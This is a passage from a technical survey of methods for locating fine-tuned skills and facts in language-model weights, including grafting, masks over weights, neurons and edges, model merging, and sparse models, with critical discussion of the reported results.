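In the earlier example of lamp P, the signal is *a* × *b* and the lamp needs 0.5. Suppose pretraining left *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.2, and fine-tuning raised them to 1.4 and 0.4, giving a signal of 0.56. Grafting *a* alone gives 0.28 and grafting *b* alone gives 0.4, so a mask over the finished update must select both. If the weights can be trained further, *b* can rise to 0.5 while *a* returns to 1, so that only one weight differs from its pretrained value.

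After ordinary fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues train their row and column gates together with the update, solving

minimize Σ σ(l_i) over the gates and the update, subject to L_task ≤ ε,

where l_i is the logit of gate i and ε is the highest task loss they accept. Training stops when the share of closed gates no longer grows or performance drops too far.

Joint training switched off a share of the update 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as masking alone did. With 81% of the update switched off, the 8-billion-parameter model still refused 96.5% of harmful requests, compared with 100% after ordinary fine-tuning.

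The results for Mistral-7B suggest that some of the discarded changes had hurt the model's performance. Ordinary fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 59.8% to 50.1%. After joint training switched off 59% of the update, the model scored 57.0% and still refused 97.5% of harmful requests. But joint training also kept changing the remaining weights, which may account for some of the recovery.

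Lin and colleagues call the resulting set of weights necessary by construction, because every weight outside it has its original value, so resetting the set restores the original model. This is true of the set as a whole, but part of it might be enough to produce the behaviour.

### Few components after changes to every weight

An update that is spread over the whole model can still act through only a few components. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of Pythia-410M separately on three sets of questions. Asiaee then ran each fine-tuned model and the original on the same input, and copied the outputs of selected attention heads and MLP blocks from the fine-tuned model into the original. This patching between models transfers activations and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

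The gain from fine-tuning is the increase in the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens, including the end-of-answer marker. Five of the 408 heads and MLP blocks recovered 93% of this gain on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 103% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The patched model therefore did slightly better than the fine-tuned one on PubMedQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, five components recovered 34% and sixteen recovered 69%.

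These figures are limited as evidence about skills because the end marker accounted for 89% of the gain on MMLU and about 60% on PubMedQA. The models had therefore largely learned to stop after giving an answer. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance, and the model trained on PubMedQA answered "yes" to almost every question. On GSM8K, where the end marker accounted for only 6% of the gain, many more components were needed.

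A component's output also depends on the computation before it. If fine-tuning changes thousands of weights in early layers, copying the output of a later MLP block transfers their combined effect on that block. The five components can therefore be sufficient even if no small set of weights is. Most of the top components were MLP blocks, each with about 8 million weights in this model.

How much a component's output changed was again a poor guide to its importance. In a larger Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, patching the five components that mattered most when patched one at a time recovered 94% of the gain on PubMedQA. Patching the five whose outputs had changed most made the original model worse, by an amount equal to 71% of the gain.

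Asiaee also tested whether the important components are good places to train. LoRA adapters in transformer layers chosen by patching scores did slightly worse on GSM8K than adapters of the same total size in randomly chosen layers. On the other two sets, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. But Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads alone, and MLP blocks generally ranked highest, so the experiment didn't test the best locations that patching had found.

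## Do the selected weights transfer to other tasks and combine with one another?

The weights that a mask selects for a skill might also support that skill on new kinds of data, help with related tasks, combine with the weights for other skills, or play the same role in another model. The evidence for these four claims gets weaker in roughly that order.

### New data for the same skill

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset and tested it on others that require a similar judgement. When the datasets were similar, grafting helped little or not at all. For example, after training on SST-2 film reviews, the grafted model scored 81.5% on IMDb reviews, compared with 81.3% for BitFit, which trains only the biases.

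Larger shifts gave different results. MPQA contains text from news articles, whereas SST-2 and Yelp contain reviews. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, while QNLI pairs a question with a passage. The researchers left out MNLI's and SNLI's neutral pairs, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the new data.

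| Method | Weights trained or grafted | MPQA to Yelp | MPQA to SST-2 | QNLI to MNLI | QNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| Learned graft | 0.01% | 83.7% | 84.6% | 71.8% | 80.1% |
| Learned graft | 1% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Learned region, retrained | 0.01% | – | – | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| BitFit | 0.1% | – | – | 60.5% | 57.4% |
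| LoRA | 0.4% | 83.9% | 79.6% | 64.2% | 68.5% |

The smallest graft beat full fine-tuning by 6 to 18 points, but scored 0.8 points lower on MPQA itself and 3.3 lower on QNLI. The number of changed weights can't fully explain the improvement, because BitFit did worse than full fine-tuning, and LoRA's average over the four tests rose from 64.9% to 74.1% when it trained eight times as many parameters.

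Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that grafting captures the core of the skill and leaves out the peculiarities of the dataset. That may be right, but the advantage seems to come from the values the grafted weights took while all the others were training too, rather than from their location. The retrained region consists of the same weights as the graft, yet it did 5 points worse on MNLI and 14 points worse on SNLI, where its scores varied a lot between runs.

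WiSE-FT uses no mask and moves every weight only part of the way from its pretrained to its fine-tuned value. On sentence pairs, the best WiSE-FT setting reached 79.6% on the new data and the best graft 80.0%, but the graft kept more accuracy on the original task (84.2% against 80.5%). On sentiment, WiSE-FT had the better trade-off between the two accuracies. This comparison also suggests that limiting the weight update matters more than choosing which weights to update.

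### Related tasks

To see whether the region for one task helps with another, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a single RoBERTa on eight datasets at once and then learned a separate mask for each. They measured the effect of a region γ on a task t by its relative gain:

Rel(γ, t) = (P_γ,t − P_0,t) / (P_1,t − P_0,t),

where P_0,t is the accuracy of the pretrained model, P_1,t that of the model trained on all eight tasks, and P_γ,t that of the grafted model. If these are 60%, 90% and 84%, the relative gain is 24/30, or 0.8.

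The regions shared few weights, and most regions helped only with their own task and a few similar ones. The regions for SST-2 and CR, a set of customer reviews, each helped with the other's task, as did those for MNLI and SNLI. MRPC and QQP are both paraphrase tasks, but the MRPC region helped with QQP and not the reverse. The QNLI region also helped with QQP, presumably because both tasks contain questions.

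All eight datasets shaped the weight update from which the masks select, so the values in the SST-2 region had already adapted to customer reviews, and this is not quite transfer to a new task. The tests on new data are less affected by this problem. The measure may also partly explain the one-sided result. MRPC contains many more paraphrases than other pairs, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" gets a high F1 score. If multi-task training improved only a little on the pretrained score, the relative gain is unreliable because it is calculated by dividing by that small improvement.

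He and colleagues found a similar pattern in models they had fine-tuned separately on twelve language tasks. With 1% of the weights selected for each task, most pairs of masks had an IoU below 5%. Pairs among the four sentiment tasks overlapped most, some above 10%. In these pairs, fine-tuning on each task changed the shared weights in almost exactly the same direction.

An IoU of 5% is low, but random masks of this size would reach only 0.5%. The masks also select LayerNorm parameters disproportionately often, which raises the overlap expected between unrelated tasks. If two masks both selected all of RoBERTa's roughly 37,000 LayerNorm parameters and shared no others, their IoU would be about 2%. That could account for much of the overlap between most pairs, but not between the sentiment tasks.

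### Several skills in one model

If each region carries one skill, grafting several regions together should give a model with exactly those skills. Eight tasks have 255 possible combinations, so training a separate model for each would be impractical. Panigrahi and colleagues tested grafting on five groups of tasks, using the union of the regions in each group. The grafted models kept around 70% of the accuracy gains on the tasks in the group and related ones, but not on other tasks. Training the combined region for ten more gradient steps, using the losses of all the tasks in the group, raised this to around 80%.

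The regions had an advantage here because they all came from one multi-task model. A weight shared by two regions has the same value in both, and joint training had already made the values for different tasks compatible.

In continual learning, a model learns one task after another, and training on a new task often damages its performance on earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Panigrahi and colleagues first found a region for each of three tasks by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on each. They then trained one model on QNLI, AG News and SST-2, in that order, updating only the weights in each task's region that were not in any earlier region. To test a task, they kept the trained values in its region and all earlier ones, and reset every other weight to its pretrained value.

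| Training | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| One task after another, all weights | 67.5% | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| One task after another, regions only | 86.5% | 90.8% | 92.5% |

The QNLI result is weak evidence that the regions can coexist, because the test removes everything the model learned after QNLI and so rules out forgetting by construction. The scores for the later tasks are better evidence, since those tests include the earlier regions. The loss was 2.3 points on AG News and zero on SST-2. The method also requires an extra training run for each task, and someone has to tell the model which task each input belongs to.

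*Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much longer training sequence. The researchers sorted instructions into six kinds of thinking, such as remembering, analysing and creating. For each kind, they selected the weights with the largest average gradients, without learning a mask. A classifier then assigned each of 1.4 million training instructions to one of the six subnetworks, and training updated only that subnetwork. Of the methods they compared, this one had the highest average score on five benchmarks.

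Jiang and colleagues report that the subnetworks overlap by less than 0.002%, measured as intersection over union (IoU). This figure is hard to interpret without the size of the subnetworks, since two random masks that each selected 0.004% of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.002%. The gradients also came from asking the model to name the category of an instruction, not to carry it out, so the selected weights may matter for recognizing a creative task and not for being creative. The researchers caution that the separation doesn't prove functional independence. It could still reduce forgetting, simply because each instruction changes few weights.

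### Merging separately fine-tuned models

Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model without training on all their tasks together. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds up their weight updates τ_t (also called task vectors) and multiplies the sum by a constant:

θ_merged = θ_pre + α Σ τ_t.

A model made by merging several fine-tuned models usually does clearly worse on each task than the model fine-tuned for that task. If the updates interfere because they change the same weights, confining each one to a small region that barely overlaps with the others should help.

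Localize-and-Stitch, a method by He and colleagues, builds on this idea. It grafts the 1% region for each task onto the same pretrained model. Where several masks select the same weight, it averages their changes. For example, if two masks select a weight and their tasks' updates change it by 0.3 and −0.1, the merged model changes it by 0.1. If only the first task's mask selects the weight, the merged model changes it by the full 0.3, regardless of the second task's update. The table compares the results with those of the single grafts reported earlier.

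| Tasks | Fine-tuned separately | Grafted separately | Task arithmetic | Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 language tasks, RoBERTa | 81.1% | 80.4% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| 8 image tasks, CLIP | 90.5% | 89.5% | 70.1% | 79.9% |

Localization lowers scores by at most one point, and the merged models do far better than task arithmetic. But combining the grafts still lowers scores by 4.5 points on the language tasks and 9.6 on the image tasks. Merging the eight image regions changed about 7% of the weights, close to the 8% it would have changed if none of them overlapped, so overlap is unlikely to explain so large a loss.

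In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks but let each task change only its own random eighth of the weights, so no two updates could conflict over a weight. Merging the updates with task arithmetic still reduced average accuracy from 89.8% to 68.8%. This was almost the same proportional drop as with ordinary fine-tuning, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 71.5%.

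The two-lamp network shows how this can happen. Suppose one task raises *b* from 0.2 to 0.6, which lights P, and another lowers *a* from 1 to 0.5 to weaken the signal at Q. The two updates share no weights. But the signal at P is *a* × *b*, which is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in the merged network, so P stays dark. Updates to separate weights can still affect the same function, because each weight acts on signals that other weights have produced.

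Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not To Interfere*, therefore limit how each update affects the model's predictions instead of which weights it changes. Before merging, they train each fine-tuned model further with two losses. One preserves its predictions on its own task, and the other makes it agree with the pretrained model on inputs from the other tasks, much like the maintenance losses in the GPT-2 experiments. In one test, they added the full updates for seven other tasks to a model that reads house numbers with 97.6% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 41.0% with the ordinary updates but only to 94.9% with the adapted ones.

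The adaptation raised the best merged score on the eight image tasks from 87.7% to 89.8%. For five specialized versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the best average from 66.0 to 68.9, above the 66.5 that the specialists averaged on their own tasks. This method does not force the updates into different weights, so successful merging does not require disjoint regions either.

Masks remain competitive for merging larger models, even when they aren't learned. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared eight merging methods on Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Localize-and-Stitch scored consistently high, both with a learned mask and with one that selects the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. Models trained on all the tasks together still did better than merged models on those tasks when the tasks were balanced and didn't conflict.

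### What a merged update contains

Wang and colleagues also asked whether adding updates destroys the separate skills or only hides them. They tried to recover each task's update from the sum, τ_sum, with a mask they call a TALL-mask. For each weight, there are two options. Keeping the summed change leaves an error of |τ_sum − τ_t|, and resetting the weight to its pretrained value leaves an error of |τ_t|. The mask keeps the change if

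|τ_t| ≥ λ_t |τ_sum − τ_t|,

where λ_t is a constant that the researchers tune for each task. No gradient descent is needed.

Suppose three tasks change a weight by 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, for a sum of 0.6. With λ_t = 1, the first task keeps the summed change, because 0.5 is more than 0.1. The other two reset the weight, because 0.1 is less than 0.7 and 0.2 is less than 0.4.

On 20 image tasks, the masks raised accuracy from 60.6% with task arithmetic to 90.6%, compared with 91.3% for the separate models. Storing the pretrained model, the sum and 20 masks took 8.2 gigabits, compared with 57 for the separate models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the sum preserves the information for each task. *Model Merging* (2026) also takes the result as evidence that merging hides this information without destroying it.

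That conclusion is slightly too strong. Each mask has one bit per weight, and the researchers calculated it from the update they wanted to recover, so the mask itself may supply much of the information, as Mallya and colleagues' masks did for bird species. A useful control would be to build a task's mask over a sum that leaves out that task's update.

Wang and colleagues also used the masks to develop a merging method, Consensus Merging. It keeps the weights that at least two tasks' masks select and resets the rest, which they call "selfish" if only one mask selects them and "catastrophic" if none does. With a larger image model and 20 tasks, this raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 74.0% to 78.9%.

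Localize-and-Stitch does nearly the opposite, since its regions barely overlap and most of the weights it keeps are selected for only one task. Both methods improve on task arithmetic, so weights selected for a single task can't be harmful in general. A TALL-mask selects a weight when the summed change across tasks is close to the task's own change, whether or not the task needs it, whereas a learned mask selects a weight because that improves performance on the task.

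Later methods change both the masks and how they use them. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) combines task masks with a consensus mask over repeated rounds of merging. *CASS* (2026) uses forward passes on unlabelled data to select whole attention heads and neurons, then resets the rest of each update before merging.

### From one model to another

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have weights that correspond by position. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* to restore abilities that a model had lost. A version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics had become worse at science questions in nine languages. The researchers ran it and the general version on the same inputs and selected the channels whose activity differed most. Each channel is one output of a weight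 matrix and corresponds to one row of weights. The researchers then moved the selected rows, which make up 4.7% of the parameters, 40% of the way towards the general model's values.

Average accuracy on the science questions rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, compared with 13.4% for task arithmetic, while accuracy in mathematics fell only from 88.2% to 87.4%. After brief further training, science accuracy reached 19.2%, compared with 16.7% from the same training without the transfer. But these questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the general model scored only 25.5%. The specialized model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The transfer may have restored its ability to answer in the required form rather than its scientific reasoning.

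Language separates the channels selected for different abilities much more than subject does, although Jin and colleagues describe these channels as disentangled. Arabic mathematics and Arabic science shared 81% of their selected channels, and the English pair shared 68%. Pairs in different languages shared 21–31%, far above the 1% expected by chance. Comparisons between different fine-tuned models yielded many of the same channels for the same ability. This suggests that a selection might carry over between such models, but any two comparisons shared a model, which could produce part of the agreement.

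Transfer is harder between models with different pretraining. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) took the weight updates for five image tasks from one CLIP model and added them to another with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The second model's average accuracy barely changed, from 54.4% to 54.8%, whereas fine-tuning it directly gave 94.7%.

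The researchers then masked the update, keeping a change to a weight only if its sign should lower the second model's loss. They determined these signs from the loss gradient in the second model, calculated on one example per class. Accuracy rose to 64.5%, compared with 54.5% for random signs and about 60% for fine-tuning on the same number of examples. Flipping the changes with the wrong sign instead of dropping them worked almost as well, at 64.2%. That version takes every direction from the second model's gradient and only the step sizes from the first model's update. Giving all weights the same step size would test whether the first model contributes anything specific to the task.

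In another test, Rinaldi and colleagues combined the signs from the second model's own fine-tuning update with the sizes of the changes in the first model, and this reached 92.9%. So one well-chosen bit per weight can turn a useless update into one that provides almost all of a skill, which adds to the doubt about what TALL-masks recover from a merged update.

A mask made for one network may not fit another, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves a network's function unchanged but moves the important weights to different positions. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in image classifiers in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. They pruned one trained network to get a lottery-ticket mask, trained a second network from different random values, and matched the neurons of the two by their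 activity. Sparse training worked better with the mask reordered to fit the second network than with the original mask, especially when few weights remained.

Even the reordered mask did poorly when training started from the second network's initial random values, and it worked well only when training started from a checkpoint some way into training. In wider networks, the matching was more accurate and the reordered mask did better. Lottery-ticket masks don't locate an existing skill, so the experiment shows only that a weight's position is not enough to identify its counterpart in another network.

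No study seems to have moved a mask learned for a fact or a skill between independently pretrained language models. Holmov and colleagues' mask worked on thousands of edited models, but these were all copies of one network, so each weight was in the same position in every model. A fair test would need to match the neurons of the two models first, and then compare the transferred mask with both a random mask and one learned in the second model.

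## Single weights compared with neurons, heads, edges and other units

Csordás and colleagues masked single weights because two functions can use the same neuron without using the same weights. Their example is an LSTM gate, which controls how much of the network's state carries over to the next step. The gate has one set of weights from the current input and another from the state. One function might close the gate when a certain input arrives, and another when the state reaches a certain value. These functions share the gate but control it through different weights, which a comparison of weights would show and a comparison of neurons would miss.

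The two-lamp network behaves in a similar way if we leave out the direct connection *d*. Removing the hidden neuron darkens both lamps, so no neuron mask can separate them. A weight mask can, because removing *b* darkens only P and removing *c* darkens only Q. But some weights are shared too. Both lamps depend on weight *a*, which carries the input to the hidden neuron.

### Neuron masks and weight masks for the same facts

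Bayazit and colleagues compared the two units by training neuron masks on the same facts and with the same losses as their weight masks. A neuron mask has one entry per neuron, which switches all of that neuron's weights on or off together. The table shows the changes in perplexity for the smallest GPT-2.

| Facts | What the mask removes | Weights selected | Target facts | Control facts | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
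| WordNet | Learned weights | 1.4% | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| WordNet | Learned neurons | 4.7% | +716 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| WordNet | Random neurons | 4.7% | +24 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet | Learned weights | 0.9% | +636 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet | Learned neurons | 5.1% | +22,422 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| ConceptNet | Random neurons | 5.1% | +111 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

The neuron masks strongly suppressed the target facts, but they also raised perplexity on the control facts, by 30% for WordNet and 42% for ConceptNet. For WordNet, this was more damage than removing random neurons caused. On ordinary text, the masks did less damage than removing random neurons did, so the maintenance losses had some effect.

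The neuron masks selected three to six times as many weights as the weight masks, which may explain part of the difference. For three of the WordNet sets, the researchers also tried removing only the neurons shared by masks from three random seeds. This reduced the selection to 2.7% of the weights and the rise in perplexity on control facts from 22.3 to 3.5, but it also reduced the rise on target facts from 396 to 64. Weight masks for the same sets raised perplexity by 379 on target facts and 0.7 on control facts. A neuron mask trained with a stronger sparsity penalty might do better than the shared neurons, but selecting fewer neurons doesn't seem to be enough by itself to match the weight masks.

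The weight masks were also more precise on CommonsenseQA. When the researchers trained only a new output layer, the weight masks lowered the model's score by 14.4 percentage points on the targeted questions and 1.7 on the development questions, while the neuron masks lowered it by 6.6 and 3.7. After LoRA or full fine-tuning, the models with neuron masks did slightly better on the targeted questions than the intact model.

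### Superposition or more freedom

Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the neuron masks fail because of superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. If the neurons for the target facts also serve other facts, no selection of whole neurons can separate them. Single weights may also serve several functions, but masking them allows a finer selection.

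A simpler explanation is that a mask with more free parameters can fit any target better. In the upper half of the smallest GPT-2, a weight mask has about 42 million entries. Each neuron there has at least 768 weights, so a neuron mask has at most about 55,000. Every neuron mask is equivalent to a weight mask that selects all the weights of certain neurons. A perfect search over weight masks could therefore match the best neuron mask on the training objective, however the network stores its facts.

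In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) trained masks over the weights and edges of two pretrained speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, and of copies with random weights. One task was to recognize which of 15 vowels a speaker pronounced, where guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

| Network | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
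|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no mask | 79.8% | 55.3% |
| Pretrained, masked | 89.2% | 85.6% |
| Random weights, masked | 77.3% | 74.3% |

Wei and colleagues conclude from the gap between the last two rows that pretraining left useful circuits in the weights. This is reasonable, but the masked random network reached most of the accuracy above chance without pretraining. In Wav2Vec 2.0, it even beat the unmasked pretrained network.

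The GPT-2 masks remove weights instead of keeping them, so they can't create knowledge in this way. But the extra freedom could help training find combinations of weights whose effects on the control facts cancel out. The earlier experiment suggests that this happened to some extent, since putting back some of the selected weights at first made the model worse on the control facts.

The weight masks did less damage on the CommonsenseQA development questions, which weren't used to train the masks, and more freedom alone doesn't explain this. The masks' greater freedom and neurons' mixing of signals that serve different functions probably both contribute. One could test these explanations in the matrices that receive the outputs of attention heads, by grouping each neuron's incoming weights by head. If neurons do mix such signals, masks over these groups should be more specific than masks over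 random groups of the same size.

Larger units also help interpret the weight masks. In the attention layers, many of the selected weights belonged to a few heads, and masks for different sets of facts concentrated on similar parts of the model. The heads may therefore do something that many of these facts require, while the choice of weights within them separates one set from another. Neuron masks were also more reproducible than weight masks. Neuron masks for the same facts from different random seeds overlapped by 34–44%, compared with 3–4% for weight masks, partly because the neuron masks were larger.

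### Masking weights and edges together

The speech experiments used DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. A weight mask has no entries for the connections between components. It can disconnect a head only by removing all the head's weights, so it doesn't show which connections are necessary. An edge mask shows these connections but leaves every weight inside the connected components in place.

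DiscoGP gives each weight and each edge its own logit and samples both kinds of mask with the formula that Csordás and colleagues used. Its loss trains the selected part of the model to reproduce the original answers and the rest to give every candidate answer the same probability, with a penalty to keep the selection small. After training, the method deletes any component that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output.

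Yu and colleagues tested DiscoGP on the smallest GPT-2. In one task, the model reads that John gave a drink to someone and has to choose John or Mary as the recipient. In another, it completes facts such as the capital of Canada.

| Task | Mask over | Weights kept | Edges kept | Accuracy, selected part | Accuracy, remaining model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Weights | 1.87% | 100% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
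| Names | Edges | 100% | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Names | Both | 1.79% | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Facts | Weights | 3.58% | 100% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| Facts | Edges | 100% | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.3% |
| Facts | Both | 3.25% | 2.09% | 98.5% | 0.3% |

All three kinds of mask found a selection that was sufficient and largely necessary, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one unit over another. The joint mask has the advantage of narrowing down both the weights and the connections. For the names task, the weight mask left 94% of the components in use, while the joint mask left 17%.

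The masks for facts also selected weights and edges in different places. Most of the selected weights were in MLPs, especially in the lower layers, while the selected edges in the upper layers mainly ran from MLPs to attention heads. This fits the account in which MLPs retrieve a fact and attention carries it to the end of the sentence, and is another sign that the upper-layer masks of Bayazit and colleagues missed part of what recall depends on.

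Yu and colleagues then compared the masks for different grammatical tasks. Two of the tasks test whether a pronoun such as "themselves" agrees with its subject, one in number and the other in gender. The masks for these two tasks overlapped by 18% for edges but only 0.9% for weights. The researchers suggest that weights store information and edges determine how the model uses it, so similar tasks can share connections while needing different information. But the low overlap in weights may just reflect an unstable search, since even weight masks for the same facts can share very few weights.

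ACDC, an older edge-finding method, did much worse in their comparison. When the researchers set all the unselected edges to zero, ACDC's selection scored 51.6% on the names task, about the same as guessing. ACDC had chosen its edges with a different test, which replaces an edge's signal with the one from an altered prompt. The replacement signals were very similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two signals point in the same direction. Yu and colleagues conclude that replacement leaves most of the information in place. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the small difference between the signals could be the part that identifies the name. The result mainly shows that edges chosen with one baseline, such as signals from an altered prompt, may not be sufficient with another, such as zero.

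*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites DiscoGP's results as the state of the art but masks only edges, not weights, partly because edge masks alone are easier to analyse mathematically.

### Models trained to use few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose individual weights are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They describe superposition as the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger, untangled sparse network, so a network trained to be sparse might need less superposition.

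To find the part of a model that performs a task, researchers learned masks over nodes, such as neurons and the individual channels through which components read from and write to the residual stream. They fixed each unselected node at its average value over the training data. These masks don't select single weights, but in the models they studied, every connection between two nodes is one weight and each node has few connections, so the result can still be examined weight by weight.

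Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same training loss. One model needed only nine connections to determine whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another indicates which kind it is. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total.

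Researchers can use a description this detailed to predict errors that a mask alone would not reveal. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly, as did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In preliminary experiments, they trained sparse models to mirror dense ones, and changing a meaningful signal in the sparse model could shift the dense model's predictions in the expected direction.

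Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights have a recognizable role. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. A rule counted as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only on the other tokens recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and work on new text.

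By the strictest test, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had such a rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The figures for dense models are low partly because a single weight has little effect there, and small effects are hard to measure reliably. A set of weights can also have a clear function even when the individual weights don't. Still, the result means a weight mask on an ordinary language model will mostly select weights that nobody can interpret individually.

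### The same weights at different positions

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the choice between pretrained and fine-tuned values depends on the position t in the text:

θ_c(t) = θ_ft,c if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_pre,c otherwise,

where c is a component such as one weight matrix. The researchers fine-tuned four language models, including Gemma 1.1 and GPT-2 XL, on 1,000 invented facts about actors who appear in a film together. They then gave the models one actor's name and tested whether the other's was among the five most probable next tokens.

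Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt almost matched the performance of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except at these two positions gave near-zero accuracy. In some models, one of the two positions alone gave a substantial part of the performance.

This suggests two routes for recalling a new fact. The model can add the fact to the residual stream as it reads the name, and the pretrained weights can then extract it at the last token. Alternatively, the pretrained weights can process the name as usual, and the fine-tuned weights can retrieve the fact at the last token. A fixed mask can show that a matrix matters, but not whether it matters at the name or at the last token.

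Copying activity from one model into another doesn't show whether a late layer retrieved the fact or only passed it on, because that layer's activity also reflects the earlier layers. Dynamic grafting changes the layer's computation without changing the signals it receives.

A model trained on "A appeared with B" usually doesn't learn that B appeared with A. The researchers used this to narrow down the route at the last token. They trained one model on the actors in a single order, so that it learned the task but not the facts they would test, and another on both orders. At the last token, they replaced parts of the first model with the corresponding parts of the second. In Gemma and Llama 3, replacing the MLPs and the matrices that combine the attention heads' outputs was nearly enough to supply the missing facts. The route at the last token was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

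When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, the same two positions together were again nearly sufficient, but each alone was less effective than with the invented facts. The method works with whole matrices and tests only combinations that the researchers choose, so it doesn't identify which weights within a matrix matter. Learning a separate weight mask for each of the two positions would distinguish both the positions and the individual weights.

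### Rank-one parts and adversarial removal

Single weights may be the wrong unit, even though they are the smallest. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's computations need not correspond to single weights, neurons or heads.

A weight mask can fail to separate two functions that share weights. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which responds only to the sum of its two inputs, and a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which responds only to their difference. If a network uses the sum for one function and the difference for another, each function involves all four weights. A mask can only keep each weight or set it to zero, so it can't remove one function and preserve the other.

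Both of these matrices are rank-one, like the change that a ROME edit makes, meaning that each is the product of a column vector and a row vector. A rank-one part of a 768-by-768 matrix can involve all of the matrix's roughly 590,000 weights, but 1,536 numbers are enough to describe it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also object to testing a mask only by removing all the unselected weights at once, because the effects of those weights can cancel out. Suppose a lamp lights when its total input is at least 0.5, and three weights supply 0.6, 1 and −1. The total is 0.6, so the lamp is lit. It stays lit if a mask keeps only the weight that supplies 0.6, which makes the other two look irrelevant. But removing only the weight that supplies 1 leaves −0.4, and the lamp goes dark. If the unselected weights didn't matter, removing any combination of them, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

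Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, applies this stricter test while it learns how to divide each weight matrix into rank-one parts. A separate network estimates the importance g of every part at every token, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays fully active, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Some values of r are random. An adversary chooses others by gradient ascent, looking for those that change the model's predictions most. Training keeps the predictions close to the original under both kinds of removal, while penalties push the importances down and discourage parts that are active on many tokens.

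The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts. On average, 205 of them (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. With only the important parts active, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The parts therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but leave out a good deal of what it learned later.

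Many of the parts have recognizable roles, and those in the attention layers usually span several heads. For example, one pair in the second layer makes several heads attend to the preceding token. A mask over heads would split this function across those heads, and removing any one of them would also affect whatever else it does.

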